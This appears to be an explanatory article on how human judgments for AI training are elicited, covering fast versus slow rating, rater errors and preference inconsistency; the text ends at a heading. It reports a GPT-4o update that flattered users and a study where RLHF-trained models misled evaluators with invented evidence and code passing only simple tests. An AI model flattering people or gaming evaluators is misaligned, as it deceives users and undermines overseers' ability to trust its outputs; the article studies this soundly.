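# Eliciting considered human judgments: methods that combine fast and slow thinking, and whether they improve answers

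## What does it mean to combine fast and slow thinking when asking for a judgment?

Companies that build AI systems train and check them partly against human judgments. People rate a model's answers or say which of two they prefer. The quality of those judgments depends in part on the elicitation, meaning the procedure for getting an answer from a person: the question, its format, the time allowed, the aids available and the order of the steps. Psychologists, forecasters and AI safety researchers have devised procedures that keep a person's first impression and add deliberation to it, for instance by allowing more time or by having two debaters argue the matter for them.

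Suppose an annotator (someone who rates AI outputs) compares two long answers to a medical question. The patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A is tidy and reassuring. Answer B is blunter and warns that taking the two drugs together can strain the kidneys. She reads both in about a minute and picks A because it seems more complete. But she keeps thinking about the warning, so she looks up the interaction, finds that B is right and that A never mentions it, and changes her vote. Both times she was judging which answer would serve the patient better, but she knew more the second time.

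The example is made up but plausible. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants who did not know the source of an answer rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Bloomberg, quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, reported that Google contractors without specific expertise had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses, with deadlines that could be as short as three minutes.

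### How a vote becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses votes like hers to change a model. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores. They then train the AI system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model. As Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, sets it out, the probability that people choose answer $y_1$ over answer $y_0$ to a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

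$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the expected vote is an even split. If their scores differ by 1, it is roughly 73 to 27. Developers choose the scores that make the observed votes most likely, so they treat an even split as evidence that the two answers are about equally good.

Xing's objection is that an even split can come about in two ways. The answers may really be close in value. Or one of them may be much better in a way that takes work to notice, like a missing drug warning. To separate these cases, Xing writes the quantity inside $\sigma$ as

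$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the gap a person would see after weighing everything relevant, $\beta$ is how much attention she gives to it, and $\eta$ is a pull that has nothing to do with the merits, such as a liking for a familiar format. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the better medical answer deserve a lead of 2. With full attention ($\beta = 1$) and no outside pull, 88% of votes go to it. Cut attention to 0.1 and its share drops to 55%, which looks like a near tie. Add a pull of 0.5 toward the more polished answer and only 43% of votes go to the better one. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher, and training pushes the AI system toward more answers of that kind. Ten times as many votes would only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

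Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing constructs a theoretical example with three answers in which the majority prefers the better answer in each pair, but the fitted scores rank the second-best answer first because people looked closely at some pairs and barely at others. The supporting evidence comes from public votes on pairs of chatbots, which contain patterns that no single score per chatbot can reproduce. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but differences in taste among the voters could produce them too.

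In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The post does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Still, a thumbs-up is about as quick a judgment as anyone can give, and OpenAI used it in training alongside slower ones.

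### Kinds of thinking and amounts of time

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into two types. Type 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, while Type 2 is effortful and deliberate, as when someone works through a calculation or checks a claim against a reason to doubt it. Many texts call them System 1 and System 2, names that Stanovich and West introduced, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Psychologists still dispute how cleanly the two types can be separated.

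An experimenter cannot easily see which kind of thinking a person is using, but can time the person and control what they may look up. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) separated fast and slow judgments on this basis. A fast judgment takes roughly 30 seconds or less, while a slow one may involve extended reasoning, research or discussion with other people. They note that this only resembles psychologists' division between fast and slow thinking, because a fast judgment can rest on quick analysis.

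The weight of $600 in quarters, one of their estimation topics, is an example. A person asked whether the coins weigh more than 300 pounds can reason that there are 2,400 of them, that 300 pounds would mean only eight coins to the pound, and that a quarter weighs much less than an eighth of a pound. This may take her 20 seconds, nearly all of it Type 2 thinking.

A judgment can also take a long time and still be intuitive, as when someone spends an hour collecting reasons for a conclusion she reached in the first second. An impression formed slowly can still be sound, though. OpenAI's expert testers spent a good deal of time with the GPT-4o update before its release, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

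The annotator's minute falls between the two time categories. In the estimation task that Evans and colleagues ran, participants had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to change it, and then another 180. Her first vote would be a medium judgment by that schedule. The exact border between categories matters less than the fact that she had not yet looked anything up.

### Irving and Askell's case for studying human answers

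In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell set out the general argument behind much of this work. They argue that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to learn them by asking people about many particular cases, and the resulting system can be only as good as the answers. They expect direct questions ("Is A better than B?") to draw mostly Type 1 answers, but think developers should learn what people would say using Type 1 and Type 2 thinking together. They say that only experiments with people can settle how different ways of asking work in practice.

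They give four reasons why a direct answer may be wrong.

Bias is the most familiar problem with answers to direct questions. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Each employer was in effect answering a direct question about whether to call the applicant back, and most people would agree that the name should not affect the answer.

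People may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions span more fields than any one person knows. Rating work can make this worse by requiring people to judge topics they don't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report that Google told contractors who evaluated its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise.

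People also have a limited capacity to reason. Someone could know every relevant fact about a city and still be unable to work out its best transit system, especially in a few minutes.

The remaining reason is that correctness may be local. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount may be at least half in one community and something different in another. Irving and Askell note that an experimenter could find the local standard by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Small changes of wording can matter in ordinary moral questions too. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short summary of the paper, mentions that people's ratings of how wrong an act is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

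More thinking time helps with some sources of error more than others. It may let a person catch a bias, if she suspects one, and it stretches her capacity somewhat. But she can't work out a drug interaction she has never heard of just by thinking longer; she needs a reference work or an expert. Nor will more thought help if the question is about the wrong thing or goes to people from the wrong community. So a useful definition of slow judgment has to include research and discussion as well as thinking time.

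To define the right answer when people's actual answers fall short in these ways, Irving and Askell borrow the idea of reflective equilibrium from philosophy. It usually means the state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles agree, after she has corrected each in the light of the other. In their more idealised version, the right answer is the one she would give if someone had pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, she had all the world's knowledge, and she could think for as long as she liked.

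No one can carry out that procedure, so it serves as an ideal to aim for. Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes, with reasoning playing a significant but limited part. They also expect that people and cultures would still disagree after following the procedure. Where disagreement or uncertainty remains, they want an AI system to recognise this and either choose an action that is reasonable on all the competing views or leave the question for people to deliberate further.

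### Why the target is a combination

One reason to collect fast answers as well as slow ones, despite their fallibility, is that intuition carries information that reasoning may fail to recover. Irving and Askell allow that people can have correct intuitions about values without being able to state the rules behind them. A procedure that counted only stated reasons would discard those intuitions. Quick factual guesses also carry information. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an algorithm that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. In their data, slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, though by less than they had hoped.

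Deliberation is also expensive. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately hard query. At that rate an annotator gets through eight or nine pairs an hour, against sixty for someone who spends a minute on each. (Asking annotators to mark the good and bad passages as well raised the time only to 455 seconds, so once a person has read carefully, getting more out of her can be cheap.)

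Xing's model gives a rough way to compare slow votes with quick ones. The number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, so doubling attention is worth as much as collecting four times the votes. If an annotator who takes twice as long also attends twice as well, each slow vote is worth four quick ones but takes only as long as two. If the extra time raises her attention by only a fifth, a slow vote is worth about 1.4 quick ones and still takes as long as two, so quick votes are the better use of time. Doubling the time breaks even when attention rises by about 41%. This arithmetic leaves out the pull $\eta$, which averaging more votes does not remove.

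*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), builds on Irving and Askell's paper. It lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time helps or hurts overall, since they then produce less training data. It adds that both very easy and very hard choices should ideally be quick, because further thought changes little in either case.

Slow judgment can also go wrong. In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, a layperson followed a whole debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science and sided with the one who was lying. This happened because of a misunderstanding of the question that nobody had noticed and that further argument did not correct.

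### Methods and yardsticks

The procedures that try to get the benefit of both kinds of thinking fall into a few families:

- Extra time or an instruction to think harder leaves the question alone and changes only the effort that goes into it.
- Reconsideration asks a person for a first answer and then for a second, either alone or after discussion with others.
- Decomposition replaces one hard question with smaller ones and combines their answers.
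- In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one.
- A critique gives the person who must rate an answer a written list of its flaws.
- Structured reflection on values has people test their particular judgments against their principles.
- Prediction from fast answers uses many cheap quick judgments and a few expensive slow ones to estimate what people would say after deliberating.

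We need a measure of improvement to say that any of these methods improves judgment. Where there is ground truth, an answer that the experimenter knows independently of the person answering, the obvious measure is accuracy, such as the share of correct answers. When people give probabilities, researchers often use squared error instead. If $p$ is the stated probability that a claim is true, and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the error is $(p-y)^2$. Saying 90% gives an error of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, while saying 50% gives an error of 0.25 in either case.

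Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If a well-calibrated person gives 80% to each of many claims, about 80% of them are true. Calibration needs to be measured separately from accuracy because a person can have one without the other. Someone who says 50% to every claim on a list that is half true is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. A procedure could also raise a person's accuracy slightly while making her far too confident, which matters a good deal if others act on her confidence.

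Many questions put to annotators have no answer key, such as which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder. Answers to these questions can instead be assessed by stability, whether a person gives the same answer when asked again, and endorsement, whether she stands by it after hearing the case against it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent changes of mind after deliberation would have happened without it.

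A stable answer may still be a prejudice, and people can endorse an answer as much because of the procedure as because of their own views. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that trained subjects to judge by a chosen standard in one task, then collected their preferences in another. Rewards learned from these preferences, on the assumption that subjects followed the standard, led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's preferences. The experimenters wanted to make the data easier to learn from, but if a short training session can carry a standard over into a new task, a person's later endorsement of an answer is weaker evidence that it was theirs to begin with.

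## What goes wrong when people rate AI answers quickly?

In her first minute, the annotator judging the lisinopril answers mistook tidiness for quality and didn't check the one important claim. Raters of AI answers often make both mistakes. Less visibly, people also give scores when they have no opinion, and they form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The main studies show what ordinary ratings are like, but they did not vary how long people took, so they don't show whether haste causes these problems.

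### Confident wording, length and first impressions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes people trust an answer more. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions that made some answers cautious and others authoritative. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another scored its overall quality. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. This is how often each side found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

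| Wording of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more assertive, the crowdworkers found fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral. They also checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five kinds of instruction. The rise in their figures could be partly chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be explained by chance.

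The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, leaving little time to look things up.

First impressions seem to have mattered too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly gave it a low score, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether its statements were true. Apparently they decided the answer was bad and then found faults to match. Factual errors counted for much less than refusals to answer in the overall quality scores.

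The models in this experiment are long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but its findings about readers may still apply. Workers also preferred longer answers, until they became repetitive, and length still matters in recent data. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of known quality levels and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. By one estimate in the paper, about two thirds of their improvement over chance is associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, because better answers often need to be longer. But a rater who always picked the longer answer would look fairly competent on such data.

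### Errors that take work to find

People miss some errors even when they are trying hard to find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a time limit and paid them more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), more than most people can read in three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

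After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. People also accepted a larger share of wrong outputs as correct. On the reading task, this false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained to imitate judgments on that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general votes on chatbots. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

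The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both conditions. On the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

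The training reward explains the programming result. People in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reward didn't depend on getting harder cases right, and people with ten minutes tended not to try those cases.

Later work has weakened the paper's main claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit, which may explain much of the result. They corrected one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a version of the critique on LessWrong, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

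The critique is about how the models were trained, so it doesn't account for the errors evaluators made before any RLHF. On the reading task, people with three minutes already accepted more than four in ten wrong answers from the model at that stage. The answer key came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, which suggests the questions were manageable for someone who had time to read the whole passage. But Wen and colleagues gave all their own evaluators a time limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how much extra time would have helped.

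### Scores without an opinion behind them

Both of those studies assume there is a fact for the rater to get right or wrong. Many rating tasks instead have people report a preference, which assumes they have one. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s. Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, some gave effectively random answers. A response from someone who holds no view is called a non-attitude. People often give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

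A constructed preference is a view that a person forms while answering, from the considerations the question happens to bring to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI training data. It places annotators' responses on a range from non-attitudes to constructed preferences to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes carry no information about values, while constructed preferences carry some. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers responses that come from a misread question or a confused annotator.

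Several tests have been proposed to tell non-attitudes, constructed preferences and rater shortcuts apart. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, show the same two answers in the opposite order, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value. For a choice between two answers, the simplest measure is the share of repeated items on which a person chooses the same way. Guessing would produce a share near 50%. Choices that change on a simple repeat suggest a non-attitude, choices that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and choices that change with the order suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts.

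The repeat test used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person, 136 differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of these pairs had identical replies, and people may reasonably score different replies differently. The researchers therefore examined 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

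One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see how these scores could reflect a changing opinion of a greeting. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so, as expected, they classified all the greetings as non-attitudes. Because they classified only inconsistent responses, we can't use the 25 cases to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

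The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

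People may not notice how weak their preferences are. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants picked the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some participants then justified the response they had rejected. Others reported nothing odd but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some trace of it.

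### What filtering out inconsistent annotators did

The most widely quotable result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. It uses a different measure from the repeat and rewording tests. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts they computed

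$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one person rates every prompt about animal cruelty at 90, while another gives 20 to the mild ones and 95 to the worst. The first has a ratio of zero and counts as perfectly consistent. The second has a much higher ratio, even though she may have read the prompts more carefully.

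Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those who were less consistent. If the two halves carry equal weight, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. There is no answer key for harm here, so the gap doesn't show that the more consistent half was right.

For the majority labels, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and labeling the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The labels therefore depend on who is in the pool, but some of the changes may come from the pool being smaller.

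These analyses compare scores, not response times, so they don't measure haste. The paper mentions that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but its data can't show whether the inconsistent annotators rated faster. The researchers report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is less likely to be the whole explanation. Even someone who thought about a greeting for five minutes could give it an arbitrary score.

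### How long annotators take

In studies that timed annotators, speed was only weakly linked to quality. The comparisons of two long answers described earlier took about seven minutes each. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and individual medians ranged from 1.8 to about 7 minutes. One fast annotator was trained in rapid literary analysis, and leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower annotators.

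In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets, and their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine as they gained practice. They spent almost the same time on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where all three disagreed. But their habits changed as they sped up. In later batches, they gave the same label in longer runs and confused "negative" with "neutral" more often.

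*JudgmentBench* reports that the advantage it found for preference judgments was similar across annotation times. Its annotators agreed with the majority of their colleagues in 66.2% of cases. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that using response time to estimate how strongly an annotator preferred one answer worked poorly on the MultiPref dataset. This may be because annotators also had to spend time recording categories and reasons.

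All of this is weak evidence about what more time would do. People slow down on hard items, which they are also more likely to get wrong, and skilled readers can be both fast and accurate. Either pattern could hide a benefit of taking longer. To measure that benefit, an experimenter has to assign raters different amounts of time.

### When a quick comparison is enough

When one answer is plainly better, people usually see it quickly. Hosking and colleagues used mismatched answers as an attention check, and workers rated them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. The task paid 30 pence per pair, which suggests that a typical worker spent under a minute and a half on each.

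In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators also agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality. Agreement was substantially higher in an analysis limited to three clearly different systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" judgments to test models, because people in its retest had been so inconsistent about answers they called "slightly better". That gives cleaner data, but it leaves out the close comparisons, which matter more as models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart.

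"Plainly better" has to mean that the difference is visible to the rater, though, and in the lisinopril example it wasn't.

### Which errors more thought could fix

Deliberation should help most with errors that a rater could find but didn't look for. For example, she can catch an invented statistic if she has access to a source, time to use it and a reason to suspect the claim. An interface that splits a response into separate claims might help her notice which ones need checking.

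More time may also help with some constructed preferences. Someone who thinks longer about the reply on Kanye West may realise that it is both balanced and evasive, and decide which quality matters more to her. This could turn a passing reaction into a view she would stand by, unless she only looks for reasons to support her first reaction.

More thought won't make up for a rater's missing expertise, as with the drug interaction. It also won't produce a meaningful preference about "Hi there!", and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving such exchanges out of the data or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

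A vague criterion is harder to detect because annotators can interpret it differently and still pass every repeat test. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could give consistent answers, and more thought might only make them surer. The remedy is to ask about something more specific, such as accuracy or completeness, but the choice of criteria then influences the judgment. Hosking and colleagues had some people check for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores were more closely tied to those errors than the scores of people who had never seen the list.

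## Does more time, or an instruction to think harder, improve answers?

Psychologists have tested the effect of haste by telling some people to hurry and others to take their time, then comparing their answers. They have mostly used short puzzles with known solutions. Solving these is very different from judging a medical answer, but the experiments show what a little extra thought achieves by itself.

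### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shane Frederick introduced the cognitive reflection test in 2005. It has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. The most famous is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The tempting answer is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs $b$ dollars, the bat costs $b + 1$, so

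$$b + (b + 1) = 1.10, \qquad 2b = 0.10, \qquad b = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents. Checking the tempting answer takes a few seconds and needs only addition, so the usual explanation for the mistake is that people don't check.

High scorers on the test also do better on many other reasoning problems, but researchers disagree about why. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) recount in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* that some think the test measures a reflective style of thinking, while others think it mostly measures mathematical ability. Either way, the correlation doesn't show that a low scorer would improve by slowing down, since reflective people may also know more.

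### Answering the same question twice

The two-response design collects a person's first impression and her considered answer to the same problem. Thompson and colleagues used it in 2011, and many others have since. The participant gives the first answer that comes to mind. Experimenters usually set a short deadline, make her hold something in memory while she answers, or both, so that she has little time or attention to work the problem out. She then sees the problem again and can take as long as she likes to answer.

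In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews experiments that record people's initial and final answers, including his own with Bago from 2017. He concludes that people whose final answer is correct have typically given that answer from the start, so good reasoning does not usually consist of correcting a bad intuition. He reports a similar pattern for moral dilemmas and for choices between keeping money and sharing it.

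The pattern seems to depend on the problem, though. Lawson and colleagues used a looser version of the design, telling people to answer immediately but setting no deadline. In a pilot with the bat-and-ball problem, 8 of 88 people were right at first and 28 were right after reflection, so at least 20 corrected a mistake. In the main experiment, which used 12 other problems, accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 59.1%. If few people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, about 85% of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. Some of those initial answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easier on these problems than on the bat-and-ball problem, which asks for an exact price.

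Lawson and colleagues found no sign that committing to a first answer made people's final answers worse. Their final answers were about as accurate as those of people who answered once, at their own pace.

### De Neys's critique of the two-system account

De Neys objects to the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that certain answers can come only from deliberation. In one of his examples, people choose between two trays of marbles and win a prize if they draw a red one. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red. The large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles.

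On the traditional account, people intuitively notice only the nine red marbles and have to deliberate to consider the ratio. But people who choose wrongly on problems like this tend to be slower and less confident than they are on versions without a conflict, such as one where the large tray has 11 red marbles. This happens even when time pressure or a memory task leaves them little room to deliberate, so they seem to have registered the ratio without working it out. A few experiments have failed to find this effect. De Neys attributes the effect to practice, since adults learned fractions at school and a calculation that once took effort can become automatic.

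His other objection is that if only deliberation can produce the right answer, it's unclear what would make a person start deliberating. She couldn't notice that her intuition conflicts with the right answer until she had already worked that answer out. A third mental system that compared the two answers wouldn't help, because it would need the deliberate answer too. She could deliberate all the time, but then fast intuitions would save her no effort.

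De Neys proposes instead that deliberation starts when two intuitions of similar strength compete. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are their strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, he suggests that uncertainty could be written as

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

A person starts to deliberate when $U$ rises above some threshold and stops when it falls below it again. If the threshold were 0.7, a person with intuitions of strength 0.9 and 0.3 would have a $U$ of 0.4 and answer straight away. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, $U$ would be 0.9 and she would stop to think. Thinking then strengthens or weakens the intuitions, or produces a new answer. It can also go wrong if she uses the time to justify the mistaken intuition.

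In the lisinopril example, the annotator kept thinking because the warning in answer B still bothered her. If the model is right, someone who simply liked answer A would have stopped there. People would then be least likely to reconsider the mistakes they feel sure about.

Defenders of the traditional account can reply that participants may have deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys responds that two-response experiments often combine a deadline with a memory task, while the older experiments behind the traditional account used one or the other. He adds that tightening the limits further usually makes no difference. He concedes that no limit could prove that nobody deliberated, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds deliberation takes.

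Defenders of the traditional view can also point out that hurrying people lowers the share of answers thought to require deliberation. De Neys accepts this but thinks the effect is too small to show that only deliberation produces such answers, since many people still give them when hurried. The bat-and-ball pilot is better evidence for the traditional view, because most people who solved the problem there had first given a wrong answer.

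The dispute is about where correct answers come from. The more practical questions for elicitation are how many people start with a wrong answer they could correct themselves, and whether telling them to slow down gets them to correct it.

### Hurrying, slowing down and knowing the rule

Lawson and colleagues tested this with 1,706 people recruited online. Earlier experiments had usually compared hurried people with people told to think slowly, so a difference between the groups could mean that hurrying made answers worse, that reflection made them better, or both. Lawson and colleagues added a control group that worked at its own pace.

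Everyone answered 12 problems in statistical reasoning, two for each of six well-known biases. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

At least a day earlier, the same people had taken the cognitive reflection test and answered easier questions that used the same rules. For the Linda problem, one of these asked them to rank how likely a car was to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers, or to have both. The car doesn't suggest a misleading stereotype, so a correct ranking indicates that a person has some grasp of the rule.

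These are the results for the groups that answered each problem once:

| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Answer for a possible $0.50 bonus | 35 seconds | 60.6% |

Hurrying lowered people's scores by 6.7 percentage points, while the instruction to reflect raised them by 2.7. The harm from hurrying is well established, but the gain from reflection may be chance. Given the spread of scores, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. The group told to reflect had also done slightly better on the easier questions beforehand. When Lawson and colleagues adjusted for that, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

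Differences between people were much larger. Those who got no questions right on the cognitive reflection test solved 42.0% of the problems, while those who got all three right solved 70.4%. Knowledge of the relevant rule mattered even more. In the control group, people who had answered both of the easier questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the harder problems that required it, compared with 26.5% for people who had missed both.

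That 42-point gap partly reflects general ability, since people who know one statistical rule tend to know others. When Lawson and colleagues made the same comparison using rules that the problem didn't require, the gap was still 30.7 points. Knowing the relevant rule was the better predictor, but the experiment didn't teach anyone the rule, so we can't say how much teaching it would have helped.

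Members of the "slow" group also typically spent only eight seconds longer on a problem than people working at their own pace. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of adding a line to the instructions that asks people to reflect, but not about what an hour of work would do.

### Choosing between two stocks

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, found a clearer benefit from deliberation. In their experiment, 128 people made 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. For each choice, they saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well and how often each expert had been right. The researchers counted a choice as rational if it favoured the stock more likely to do well, given those track records and assuming the experts' errors were independent.

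People told to decide consciously and take their time made the rational choice 91% of the time, against 87% for people told to decide spontaneously and quickly, a difference of half a standard deviation. The first group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice and the second 5.6, so both were fast by the 30-second definition. No group worked at its own pace, so the gap could have arisen because hurrying made choices worse, which explained most of the gap in the experiment by Lawson and colleagues.

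Forst and Glöckner also tested whether people who deliberated reasoned differently. They compared several models of how people choose, using each person's choices, response times and confidence. One was a network in which the experts' predictions and the two options strengthen or weaken each other until one option dominates. The others were step-by-step rules, such as following the most reliable expert whose predictions for the two stocks differ. The network model best fit 59% of participants, and the mix of strategies didn't differ detectably between the two groups. With 128 people divided among several strategies, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. Still, the result suggests that deliberation can improve a judgment by leading people to carry out the same process more carefully.

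### The hard-to-read font

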